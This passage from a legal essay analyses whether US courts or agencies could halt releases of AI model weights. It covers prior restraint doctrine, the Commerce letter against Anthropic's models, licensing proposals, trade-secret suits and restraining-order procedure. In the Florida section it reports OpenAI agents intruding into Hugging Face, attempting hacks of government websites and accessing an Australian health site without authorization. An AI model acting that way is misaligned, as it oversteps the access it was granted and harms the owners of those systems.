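A challenger would find it harder to show that the letter restrained expression. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech, though a Florida judge has recognized that users have a right to receive them. Officials said they were worried about hacking, not ideas. A court could reasonably treat the letter as regulating a powerful service and only incidentally affecting speech. In that case the heavy presumption against prior restraint would not apply, and Anthropic or its customers would do better to argue that the department had exceeded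 its powers under export law.

Anthropic might have a separate First Amendment claim for retaliation if it could prove that officials had punished it for its public positions, even if the model's answers were not speech. The public evidence of retaliation is thin. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting the company. But an administration official told Axios that the government left other models alone because they did not match Mythos.

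Requiring a license to post weights would be a prior restraint in the oldest sense if weights are speech, but an ordinary export control, like one on machine parts, if they are only a tool.

An informal request can have a similar effect. On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release. The executive order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But at the end of June, according to reports cited by HSF Kramer, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organizations at the government's request. One person told Axios that the Fable 5 order had created "a de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now defy the White House. A developer that delayed a weight release after a call from federal officials could compare the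 call to Rhode Island's notices in *Bantam Books*, if it could prove the threat and was willing to sue.

### The *Freedman* safeguards

The safeguards that the Supreme Court requires of a licensing system come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. Maryland convicted him anyway. If the censors rejected a film, the exhibitor had to start a lawsuit, and state law did not guarantee a prompt court ruling.

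The Court reversed the conviction and required three safeguards. The censor must bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the license or go to court, and any restraint before a judge rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation. The procedure must also lead promptly to a judge's final decision.

Lutnick's letter provided none of these. It set no end date, and when he relaxed the order he kept the power to tighten it again. The department did not go to court, so a judge would become involved only if somebody sued. Anthropic had to apply for permission with no published standard to meet. "Alignment" with American interests is about as open-ended as "good manners" in the English licensing law of 1662.

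If the letter did not restrict protected expression, this failure has no legal consequence. But the department would have to change its method substantially before using it on a weight release. Under *Freedman*, a letter might hold the weights for a few days, but the government would then have to take its evidence to a judge.

### Licensing weight releases

Congress could write these conditions into a statute. Mark and Scher discuss a system that would require developers to get approval before releasing weights or offering access to a model. They call this an administrative prior restraint and distinguish it from a classic one, such as an injunction against a newspaper. A classic restraint would have to meet Justice Stewart's 1971 test. They think courts could uphold licensing under a less demanding test if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and if the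 government had to justify a refusal.

Mark and Scher consider such a system "far from censorship", because regulators would be testing for dangerous conduct, such as a model's attempts to gain power, and not for opinions. They contrast it with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Their view is too reassuring, because American suspicion of prior restraint began with licensing, and they accept that tests of what a model writes might face strict scrutiny. To prepare for that, they suggest basing the tests on the specific dangers that OpenAI and Anthropic already list in their safety policies.

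The paper's list of safeguards is also weaker than *Freedman* in one respect. It calls for judicial review to be available, which could leave the developer to file the lawsuit, whereas *Freedman* required the censor to do so. In an emergency, this difference determines who must assemble evidence quickly and what happens if nobody files. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute supervised the project, and its page for the retitled version, Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes the analysis as a starting point.

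In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, published in October 2026, Vagle says he thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should contain First Amendment protections regardless. Mark and Scher think weights are probably not speech, yet they also advise lawmakers to plan for a high level of protection. The practical difference is small. Mark and Scher note that a content-neutral licensing scheme may not need the procedural safeguards, while under Vagle's principle, Congress would include protections without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech.

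Vagle's approach is the more prudent one for a legislature. If Congress left the safeguards out and a court later held that weights were speech, the government could lose its licensing power in the middle of an emergency. Including them would mean unnecessary deadlines and court cases for the regulator if weights turned out not to be speech. A very short deadline could also send the government to court before it had finished testing a model. The 30 days in the June executive order give some idea of how long officials think they need.

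### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. Legion asked the court to set the order aside. In its complaint, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company that fell behind during the shutdown could not catch up (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026).

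According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion also sought a preliminary injunction and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under three statutes. One was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The Berman Amendment to that act stops the President from using it to control "informational materials", which include books and films. Legion argued that the amendment protected access to Fable 5.

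This argument had two weaknesses. First, Lutnick had relied on the Export Control Reform Act, and as Harvard Law Review points out, the Berman Amendment does not limit export controls under that law. Second, the Treasury Department's sanctions rules, which apply the amendment, protect only informational materials that already exist, and a chatbot composes its answer after someone asks a question. Weights would fit better, since the file is complete before anyone downloads it. The amendment could therefore help a developer if the President tried to block a weight release with emergency economic powers. The developer would have to rely on the exclusion for published material if the Commerce Department sent another letter.

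No judge chose between these readings, because Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls and Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, a lawyer at the firm, said the suit was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

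## What a court would need before halting a weight release

The imaginary American company that announces a weight release on Monday plans to post the file at noon on Thursday. The model has a trillion weights, also called parameters. Federal officials have tested it and say it would help people carry out mass-casualty attacks. The company disagrees and refuses to wait. Before the officials can argue about the danger in court, they have to name a law or legal principle that lets them sue.

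### Who could sue

Congress has passed no statute on weight releases, so the government's broadest legal basis for seeking an injunction is *In re Debs* (1895). In 1894 Eugene Debs's union stopped trains across much of the country to support workers at the Pullman railcar company. The government obtained an injunction, and a judge jailed Debs for contempt after he defied it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence. It reasoned that a government responsible for interstate commerce and the mail could ask its own courts to clear obstructions to them, and it did not rely on a statute authorizing the suit.

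A government lawyer would argue that a mass killing threatens the nation more than a strike does. The order in *Debs* also restricted speech by barring the strike's leaders from persuading railroad employees to stop work. But the Court decided the case long before it began striking down prior restraints, and did not consider the First Amendment. The strike was also already blocking trains, while the company's model has not yet hurt anyone.

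The opinions in the Supreme Court's 1971 Pentagon Papers case make *Debs* a weak basis for this lawsuit. Justice Black attacked the idea that judges could make a law restricting the press "in the name of equity, presidential power and national security". Justice White was "quite unable to agree" that the inherent powers of the President and the courts went so far, at least without legislation. The company could also cite *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited federal judges to the kinds of injunction that courts granted at the country's founding. That case was about orders protecting people who had not sued, but its reasoning helps a publisher because English courts of the founding period generally refused to forbid even a libel in advance.

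The officials would do better with a statute, and the closest is the federal law on biological weapons. It lets the government seek an injunction against conduct it prohibits, which includes knowingly helping a foreign state or an organization to acquire such a weapon. Knowledge would be hard to prove, because a company that posts a general-purpose model for everyone may suspect that some terrorist group will download it but doesn't know of one. Another federal law provides for prison, but not an injunction, for distributing information about making a weapon of mass destruction, and it applies only if the distributor intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows that a particular recipient plans to use it for one.

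The Atomic Energy Act authorizes injunctions, and the government might invoke it if someone could use the model to learn secret features of nuclear weapons. The government would have to argue that the weights contain Restricted Data because someone could extract such data by questioning the model. No court has decided whether that argument is correct. The Commerce Department can also act under the export rules by sending a letter without a judge's approval, as it did with Fable 5.

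A worried citizen would have little chance of halting a release in federal court, where a plaintiff needs an actual or imminent injury of their own. When a man in Hawaii asked a federal judge to bar OpenAI from operating in the state, the company replied that possible future harms from AI were not an injury and that an injunction would not cure them, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). This is OpenAI's argument, not a ruling, but it is a strong one against someone who fears an attack that might happen anywhere.

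### Florida's request against OpenAI

A state can sue on behalf of its residents, and Florida has tried something close to this. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the circuit court of Highlands County on June 1, 2026 (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). The state accused the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and releasing it without proper safeguards. Among other things, it asked the court to find that OpenAI's marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida was a public nuisance (EPIC, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

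On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that Florida wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in the state off ChatGPT, and restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language. Florida's lawyers called the request rare because, they said, OpenAI had publicly endorsed it and had asked the government "to tie them to the mast".

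Much of Florida's evidence came from OpenAI's history. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, list the intrusion into Hugging Face (a site where developers share models), attempted hacks of US government websites, and an OpenAI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. The state also quoted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board. He saw "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), Slashdot's repost of an Ars Technica report.

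These facts are better evidence than a general warning. In September 2025, Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, whereas the government had direct evidence of what a nuclear bomb could do. A year later, Florida could point to AI agents breaking into real computers, but Walker and Lotz note that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. Florida's lawyers argued that only "the grace of the Almighty" had kept an OpenAI agent from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid. They were in effect arguing that something terrible could have happened, the kind of claim Justice Brennan called "surmise or conjecture" in 1971.

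The court had apparently not ruled by early December. Florida had already spent much of the summer trying to return the case to state court, and by mid-July it was before Judge Aileen Cannon in federal court (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). A federal judge sent it back in September, finding that federal courts had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims that relied on the violation of a federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

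Even a victory for Florida would only partly help a state trying to stop the imaginary company's release. Florida mainly wants to stop OpenAI from building models, and building a model is easier to describe as conduct than publishing one. A state that sued over the release might call it a public nuisance, but if weights are speech, calling it that won't make the order valid under *Near*. A state judge may also hesitate to control what a company in another state posts for the whole world. A New Jersey judge refused to do so in the 2018 dispute over printable guns.

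### If the weights were stolen

A rival laboratory might instead recognize the model and allege that a former employee copied the weights from its servers and gave them to the company that plans to post them. The laboratory could sue under trade secret law, and it would have the strongest case of any plaintiff so far.

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Under state laws and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner can sue anyone who acquires or discloses the secret and knows, or has reason to know, that it was improperly obtained, and a judge can forbid disclosure. The laboratory would have to prove that it owned the weights and that the company knew or should have known about the theft, but not that the release would cause deaths.

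In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that an injunction against posting a computer program online could be consistent with the First Amendment, even though it accepted that the program was speech. Andrew Bunner had posted a program for decrypting DVDs, and the industry group that licensed the encryption claimed that the program contained its trade secrets. The court treated the injunction as content-neutral because its purpose was to protect property, not to suppress an idea. It also declined to apply the heavy presumption against prior restraint, partly because the injunction was based on earlier conduct by Bunner that the court assumed was unlawful.

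The industry group still lost its injunction. In 2004 a lower California court found that the program had probably spread so widely that it was no longer secret by the time the judge acted. The laboratory would face the same problem if the thief had already shared the weights online.

*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) is the company's best answer. A radio host played an illegally recorded phone call between two teachers' union officials. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he could not be made to pay damages, because he had taken no part in the recording and the call was about a matter of public concern. But the Court expressly left open whether this rule covers trade secrets. A company that knew an employee had stolen the weights would also be less innocent than the host, who had received the tape from somebody else.

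Some federal judges have been less willing than California judges to restrain publication of trade secrets. In *Ford Motor Company v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website from posting Ford's confidential documents, even though its operator had probably violated trade secret law. The judge thought a commercial interest could not justify a prior restraint. The rival laboratory might therefore get an injunction in California but not in Michigan.

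The government could not simply bring the laboratory's claim itself. In the Pentagon Papers case, White explained that when a court stops a newspaper from infringing copyright, a private owner is enforcing a private right. Brennan added that copyright protects only an author's form of expression, whereas the government was trying to suppress ideas. Trade secret law can protect ideas, but the claim still belongs to the secret's owner. The federal government doesn't own the weights of a model that a company trained itself, so it would still have to prove that releasing them is dangerous.

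### Applying Stewart's test

If the judge accepts the government's right to sue and treats the weights as protected speech, Justice Stewart's test requires the government to show that the release will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government would need different evidence for each part of that test.

Certainty is the hardest requirement to meet because an attack requires several things to happen in turn. Someone has to want to kill many people, get the model running, obtain useful answers, carry out the plan and avoid being caught. If each of these five steps had a 90% chance of happening, all five would happen only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). More realistic figures would give a much smaller chance.

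The government can reply by pointing to the number of people who might attempt an attack. If each attempt has a probability *q* of succeeding and *n* people try independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one successful attack. An expert could then testify that a successful attack was nearly certain without being able to name the attacker.

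That argument is valid, but it depends on numbers nobody has. The officials would have to estimate how many people would try, how many would succeed, and how many of those would have failed without this model. Mass-casualty attacks are so rare that past events are little help in making these estimates. Three thousand serious attempts would be an extraordinary number, and with thirty, the chance that at least one would succeed falls to about 3%.

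The harm from a release might not count as direct, because the company would be publishing a file and someone else would be committing the crime. In *Bartnicki*, the Supreme Court said it would be "quite remarkable" to suppress a law-abiding person's speech to deter someone else's lawbreaking. The Court has allowed the government to punish speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, but a general release would not meet that standard.

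Courts have been more willing to hold a speaker responsible after a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual that the killer had followed closely. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, which the imaginary company would not do. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a current lawsuit that raises a similar question, brought by a woman who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. In both cases, a court can examine what one person read and then did, whereas a judge considering the release would have to predict what strangers will do.

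Cutting off even a known user can raise a constitutional question. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, discusses a woman's request for a temporary restraining order that would make OpenAI cut off a man who had used ChatGPT to encode and send her family a death threat. Police had arrested him on four felony counts. The blog points out that her lawyers did not discuss whether an order would unconstitutionally restrict his ability to create speech with ChatGPT. The officials trying to stop the weight release could not identify the person they feared or describe what that person had done, as she could.

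If the government could show that a model breaks into hospital or power company systems on its own after one short instruction, the harm would be a more direct result of the release, because fewer human choices would come between them. Someone would still have to give the instruction, but the government could argue that almost anyone could do it.

This kind of attack would also be easier to call immediate, since a capable hacking model might do damage on the afternoon of its release, while a biological attack would probably take months to prepare. The government would argue that the court should consider when control of the weights is lost, at noon on Thursday, rather than when people die. That is a sensible reason to hear the case quickly, but Stewart wrote about immediate damage, and the release itself doesn't injure anyone.

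The government should be able to show easily that the harm would be irreparable, because a later judgment cannot undo deaths and the company cannot recall every copy of the weights. But an irreparable harm can still be unlikely, so this showing wouldn't make up for weak evidence on the other parts.

### Models that people can already download

The company would probably spend much of its time in court discussing a model that is already public. For example, someone may have released a slightly less capable model six months earlier, and thousands of people may have copies. If that model gives the same dangerous help, halting the new release would achieve very little.

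The magazine made a similar argument in the *Progressive* case, saying that its hydrogen bomb article contained only public information. The government's 1979 reply would be useful again. According to Warren, the government argued that even if a fact had already been published, the judge should compare the actual effect of the earlier disclosures with the likely effect of the new one. The government also claimed the power to censor information from public sources if someone had combined it into something dangerous.

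This second argument fits language models well, because they are trained on vast amounts of mostly public text and can combine pieces of it on request. But the argument is also dangerous, because it would apply to any good textbook. A court should ask whether the combination adds something important that people could not easily get elsewhere.

Warren gave an example of how much one missing idea can matter. In the late 1930s, French physicists studying chain reactions did not fully account for neutrons released by fission causing further fission. No nuclear physicist noticed the oversight for about a year, though it seems obvious in hindsight. A model that could spot such an error for a struggling amateur would be more dangerous than a library holding the same facts. If the older model could spot it too, the company would have a good answer to that concern.

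The comparison between the new model and an older one has to include the cost and effort of using each. A trillion-parameter model needs expensive hardware, so a smaller one that runs on an ordinary computer might be more dangerous even if it scores lower on tests. The older model might also refuse dangerous requests until someone retrained it. The government would have to test both models without their safeguards, since a determined user could remove them. Anthropic made this kind of comparison during the Fable 5 dispute.

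The government should have to make this comparison because it is asking for the prior restraint. Unclear evidence about the older model should count against the order, although Warren resolved a similar doubt in the government's favor.

### Evidence that could persuade a judge

The best evidence would come from an experiment that measures how much the model helps people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

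Those percentages represent only four or five people in each group. A trial of that size would usually miss even a doubling of the success rate. Combining results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have helped considerably or hindered slightly.

The company would cite this trial as evidence that fears about AI and biology are exaggerated. The officials would answer that the participants used models from mid-2025 and that models have improved greatly since then. Both points are reasonable, but an old trial that found no clear effect cannot show that a new model will "surely" cause an attack, so the officials would need results for the model at issue.

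A better trial for this case would compare three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and the best model already available for download, and one with the internet and the new model. The difference between the last two groups would show what the release adds. Researchers would use harmless tasks that require similar skills, remove the safeguards from both models, and state in advance what result would count as dangerous. With several hundred participants in each group, they could detect much smaller effects than Hong and colleagues could. But the work would take weeks or months, so officials who had not started before Monday would have to rely on expert opinions and short computer tests.

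Evidence about hacking is quicker to collect, because researchers can run a model against copies of real software and count its successes. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations. The review found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less clear evidence that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

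A result like that could help either side. The officials could tell a judge that the new model can do something earlier ones cannot. But if a model is seven months ahead of the trend, others may catch up in about seven months, so an order would only provide some time to repair vulnerable systems. The judge would also need to hear how an ability to exploit software leads to deaths.

The company's own documents may be the most persuasive evidence. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons risk, which covers non-novel weapons. If the imaginary company had written something similar and then announced a weight release, its lawyers would have trouble dismissing the danger as speculation. Still, a developer may apply such a threshold as a precaution, and deciding that a model needs strong safeguards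 falls far short of finding that its release would surely kill people.

If candid warnings become the government's main evidence in court, companies will have a reason to write fewer of them or to skip tests that might produce awkward results. Florida's use of statements by OpenAI and people connected with it gives other developers a reason to consider that risk.

### A one percent chance of 100,000 deaths

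Suppose the officials' evidence is good, and the judge believes there is a 1% chance that the release will lead to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, and most people would accept a delay to a software release to save that many lives. But the government would still lose under Stewart's test, because a 1% chance of an attack does not show that the damage will "surely" occur.

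*Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976) offers the government a more favorable formula. Chief Justice Burger asked whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction, a phrase he took from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a case against Communist Party leaders. Under this formula, a very serious harm can make up for a low probability, much as it does in a calculation of expected deaths.

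Burger then applied the formula strictly, considering how much publicity there would be, whether other measures could protect the murder trial, and how well the order would work. The trial judge had feared that news of the confessions would prejudice jurors, but Burger called that conclusion "speculative" because it depended on factors "unknown and unknowable". The judge also had not established that moving the trial or questioning jurors carefully would fail. All nine Justices agreed that the order was invalid.

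A judge who asks those questions can better estimate the risk of a weight release. Suppose the chance of such an attack using existing models is already 0.8%, and the new release would raise it to 1%. The release then adds 0.2 percentage points, or 200 expected deaths. If the order would prevent only half of the added risk, because similar weights will soon appear elsewhere, it would save 100 expected lives. That is still a great many people, but it is a tenth of the original figure, and the judge would also have to consider the model's possible benefits to medicine or computer security.

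The best argument for relaxing Stewart's test is that it was written for a different kind of danger. A court can wait for near certainty about a troopship because the facts are simple and an enemy is already looking for it. With weights, the government may not be sure of an attack until one happens, and by then an order would be useless. Regulators don't wait for certainty before grounding an airplane or refusing to approve a drug. If models keep improving, a rule under which courts must disregard a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths may also come to look absurd.

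Mark and Scher find some support for a lower standard in *Holder*, the case about peaceful training for terrorist groups. The Supreme Court reasoned that such training could free a group's resources for violence. Mark and Scher argue that a dangerous open model would likewise reduce the resources an attacker needs. They think courts would find this argument more convincing for biological weapons than for the fear that humans will lose control of AI. But they find no clear precedent for a valid prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

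The first argument against relaxing the test is that the 1% estimate could be wrong. If another expert put the chance at 0.01%, the expected deaths would fall from 1,000 to 10, and nobody could establish by Thursday which expert was right. An official could also always raise the expected deaths by imagining a worse attack. Warren's comparison of risks in 1979 had this weakness, and putting numbers on the risks does not remove it. The same reasoning could justify blocking a paper on a dangerous virus, a chemistry textbook or a report on a flaw in the power grid, since each might slightly raise the chance of a disaster.

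Judges would also mistakenly block many more releases. If they granted an order whenever the chance of an attack was 1%, and the estimates were right, about 99 of every 100 orders would stop a release that would not have led to one. The orders might still be worthwhile if the remaining one prevented enough deaths. But nobody would learn which order had prevented an attack, and officials could cite every year without one as proof that the orders had worked.

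A single judge in an emergency should not change the test, even though the case for changing it is serious. Congress could hear evidence over months, define the capability it feared, say how much added risk justified a delay, and set a time limit. Courts would still have to decide whether the law was constitutional. A judge who replaced "surely" with "possibly" would be making those choices alone, probably with evidence from people who had seen the model for only a few days.

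### Asking for less than a ban

The officials could improve their chances by asking for less, but removing only the dangerous parts is harder with weights than with a newspaper article. The government proposed cutting dangerous passages from articles in both 1971 and 1979. Nobody can reliably find the numbers that hold a model's dangerous ability and delete them without affecting anything else. A developer can train a model to remove its knowledge of a subject, but someone with the weights may be able to restore it. In practice, the company would either post a different model or post nothing.

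An order might forbid public downloads but let the company offer the original model on its own servers and let outside researchers examine the weights in a secure facility. This would protect more of the company's work and much of the public's access to it. Under intermediate scrutiny, those alternatives would strongly support the government's case. But if the judge treated the weights as fully protected speech, the order would still be a prior restraint on their publication.

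The government's most attractive request is for a short delay to test the model, but it has to explain what even a week would be for. Suppose the 1,000 expected deaths are spread evenly over the five years (260 weeks) after release. A one-week delay would avoid about four of them, and only if it didn't just postpone the danger by a week. Most of the delay's value would therefore have to come from what the testers learned.

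The officials should therefore tell the judge which tests they would run, who would run them, when they would finish, and what result would let the release go ahead. They should also explain why they had not done the work before Monday. If no result would change their minds, the delay is just the start of a ban. A test that could change their minds gives the judge a specific reason to consider waiting, but it may still not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraint, which applies to temporary orders too.

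The company could avoid the constitutional problem by agreeing to wait. According to Warren, the Federation of American Scientists favored a settlement in its 1979 brief and suggested that the same conflict might arise over recombinant DNA (genetic material combined in the laboratory). Such research might one day reveal a means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss. *The Progressive* refused to settle, but the imaginary company might agree to wait if the officials offered to share their evidence and promised to drop the case if the tests found nothing new.

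## How quickly a court could act

In most earlier disputes over publication, a federal judge ruled on the emergency request within about a day of filing. The officials trying to stop Thursday's release could probably get a ruling in time if they filed by Wednesday morning. Much of the delay would come before they filed, while they worked out what to tell the judge and who could swear to it.

### What Rule 65 requires

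Under Rule 65(b) of the federal civil rules (text published by the University of Iowa), a judge may grant a temporary restraining order (TRO) without notice to the other side only on two conditions. First, specific facts sworn to in an affidavit or the complaint must "clearly show" that immediate and irreparable injury will happen before the other side can respond. Second, the government's lawyer must certify in writing what they did to give notice and why the judge should not require it.

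If the judge agrees, they must put the date and hour on the order, describe the injury, and explain why it is irreparable and why they acted without notice. The order expires at the time the judge sets, which can be no more than 14 days after it is entered. The limit was ten days until 2009. The judge can extend the order once for the same period if there is good cause, and for longer if the restrained party consents.

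The court must then hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction at the earliest possible time, ahead of almost everything else on its calendar. If the government doesn't pursue the injunction at that hearing, the judge must dissolve the order. The company can also ask the judge to lift it sooner, on two days' notice or less.

As written, the 14-day limit covers only orders that a judge grants without notice, so a judge who had heard both sides by telephone might set a later date. But in *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the Supreme Court treated a TRO that had outlasted the time limit as a preliminary injunction, even though the trial judge had heard both sides. So a judge can't hold up a release for months just by calling the order temporary.

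Rule 65 normally requires the party seeking the order to post security, which compensates the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. A rival laboratory suing over stolen weights might have to post a large bond. The United States is exempt, so a developer whose release was wrongly delayed for weeks at the government's request would have no bond to collect from.

### Orders without notice

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968) makes an order without notice much harder to justify when it restrains speech. A white supremacist group held a rally in a Maryland town on August 6, 1966, and announced another for the next evening. On August 7, local officials went to a judge without telling the group and obtained a ten-day ban on rallies that would "disturb and endanger" residents. Some of the organizers received the order at 6:10 p.m., and the rally did not take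 place.

The Supreme Court set the order aside without deciding whether the danger of a riot could have justified it. The officials had not tried to contact the group, even informally, although its members were apparently still in town. The Court held that the First Amendment does not allow such an order unless the government shows that it could not notify the other side and give it a chance to take part. Maryland's offer of a hearing within two days did not solve the problem, because the rally was planned for that evening.

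Justice Abe Fortas gave practical reasons for the rule. A judge who hears only from officials gets only an interested party's version of the danger. The judge also needs to hear from both sides to draft a narrow order. In a case about model weights, for example, the company's engineers could explain whether an order against "sharing" the model would accidentally stop staff from moving it between the company's own servers.

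The imaginary company has announced its plans and presumably has lawyers whom officials could call, so officials could hardly claim that they were unable to reach it. They would do better to argue that a warning might prompt the company to post the weights at once. *Carroll* leaves a little room for this argument, because Fortas did not rule out a very short order without notice where the other side was unavailable, "or perhaps for other reasons". But officials would need some evidence that this company would post the weights before the judge could rule, and its public promise to wait until Thursday suggests that it would not.

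In 1972, four years after *Carroll*, the government obtained an order without notice against the former CIA officer Victor Marchetti, but he had signed a secrecy agreement. If a developer has made no such agreement, a judge would do better to call the company's lawyers, give them an hour or two's notice, and ask whether the company will hold the release until the hearing ends.

### The injunction and the appeal

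In deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a judge considers whether the party seeking it is likely to win the case, whether that party is likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, how the hardships to each side compare, and whether an injunction is in the public interest. This four-part test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Judges usually apply much the same test to a temporary restraining order (TRO).

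*Winter* could help either side. The Court held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm is not enough, which hurts the government if officials can only say that a model might be misused. But the Court also deferred heavily to senior Navy officers about what the Navy needed, and a government lawyer would ask for the same deference to defense and intelligence officials. If the weights are speech, the government can't meet the first requirement, that it is likely to win, unless it is likely to overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraint.

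Either side can appeal a preliminary injunction ruling immediately. A temporary restraining order is usually not appealable because it is meant to be brief, but appeals courts make exceptions when the order works like an injunction or when waiting would settle the matter. Refusing to block a release on Wednesday would settle it, because the company could post the weights on Thursday. In 1971 the appeals court in Washington overturned Judge Gesell's refusal to restrain the *Washington Post* within hours.

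A party must normally ask the trial judge for interim relief before going to the appeals court. In exceptional cases a single appeals judge can rule on the request, and a single Supreme Court Justice can then act. Justice Harry Blackmun, who had dissented in the Pentagon Papers case, acted alone in 1994 when he lifted a South Dakota court's order against a CBS broadcast.

An appeals court can also order that nothing change for a few days while it reads the papers. Such an order could be nearly as useful to the government as winning, and the court could grant it without deciding anything about the danger of the release.

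### How long earlier orders took and lasted

| Dispute | From filing to first ruling | From first order to its end |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 1971 | Same day | 15 days |
| *Washington Post*, 1971 | Same day (refused); an appeals court imposed a ban within hours | About 11 days |
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | 1 day | 17 days as a TRO; more than six months with the injunction |
| Boston subway talk, 2008 | 1 day | 10 days |
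| Printable gun files, Seattle, 2018 | 1 day | 27 days as a TRO; almost three years with later rulings, apart from short gaps |
| Bolton memoir, 2020 | 3 days from the emergency motion (refused) | No order |

The first ruling came quickly in every case, but the restraints lasted from ten days to almost three years. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order after an hour of argument because it is supposed to be provisional, but ending it takes evidence, briefs and often an appeal.

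The middle column also understates how long the government took. The Energy Department had Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article for nine days before the government sued *The Progressive*. In Bolton's case, officials received the manuscript more than five months before they filed their emergency motion, and by then the books had shipped.

### Three emergencies in 2026

A party may also lose because it waited too long. On May 7, 2026, Minnesota enacted a law against AI products that generate fake nude images of people, to take effect on August 1. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued on July 27 and asked for a TRO two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31 in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), writing that waiting nearly three months "suggests that harm is not immediate". He set a hearing for August 19.

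The court also refused a preliminary injunction on September 4. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), a press release from the winning side, quotes the court's view that xAI would have acted faster if it "genuinely feared irreparable harm". Delay was only part of the reason, since the ruling also relied on the public interest in the law. In February, a federal appeals court had taken a similar view of a state legislator who waited 16 months to seek an injunction against Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

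A developer could use this reasoning against the government. If officials tested the model in the spring, knew that the company meant to publish it, and did nothing until the week of the release, a judge might doubt that they thought it was so dangerous. The officials would have a better excuse if they had spent the time negotiating or had learned the release date only on Monday, whereas xAI had known its deadline since May.

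Anthropic had more success against the Pentagon, but it took longer than three days. The dispute began when the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, according to the court's opinion, reposted as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

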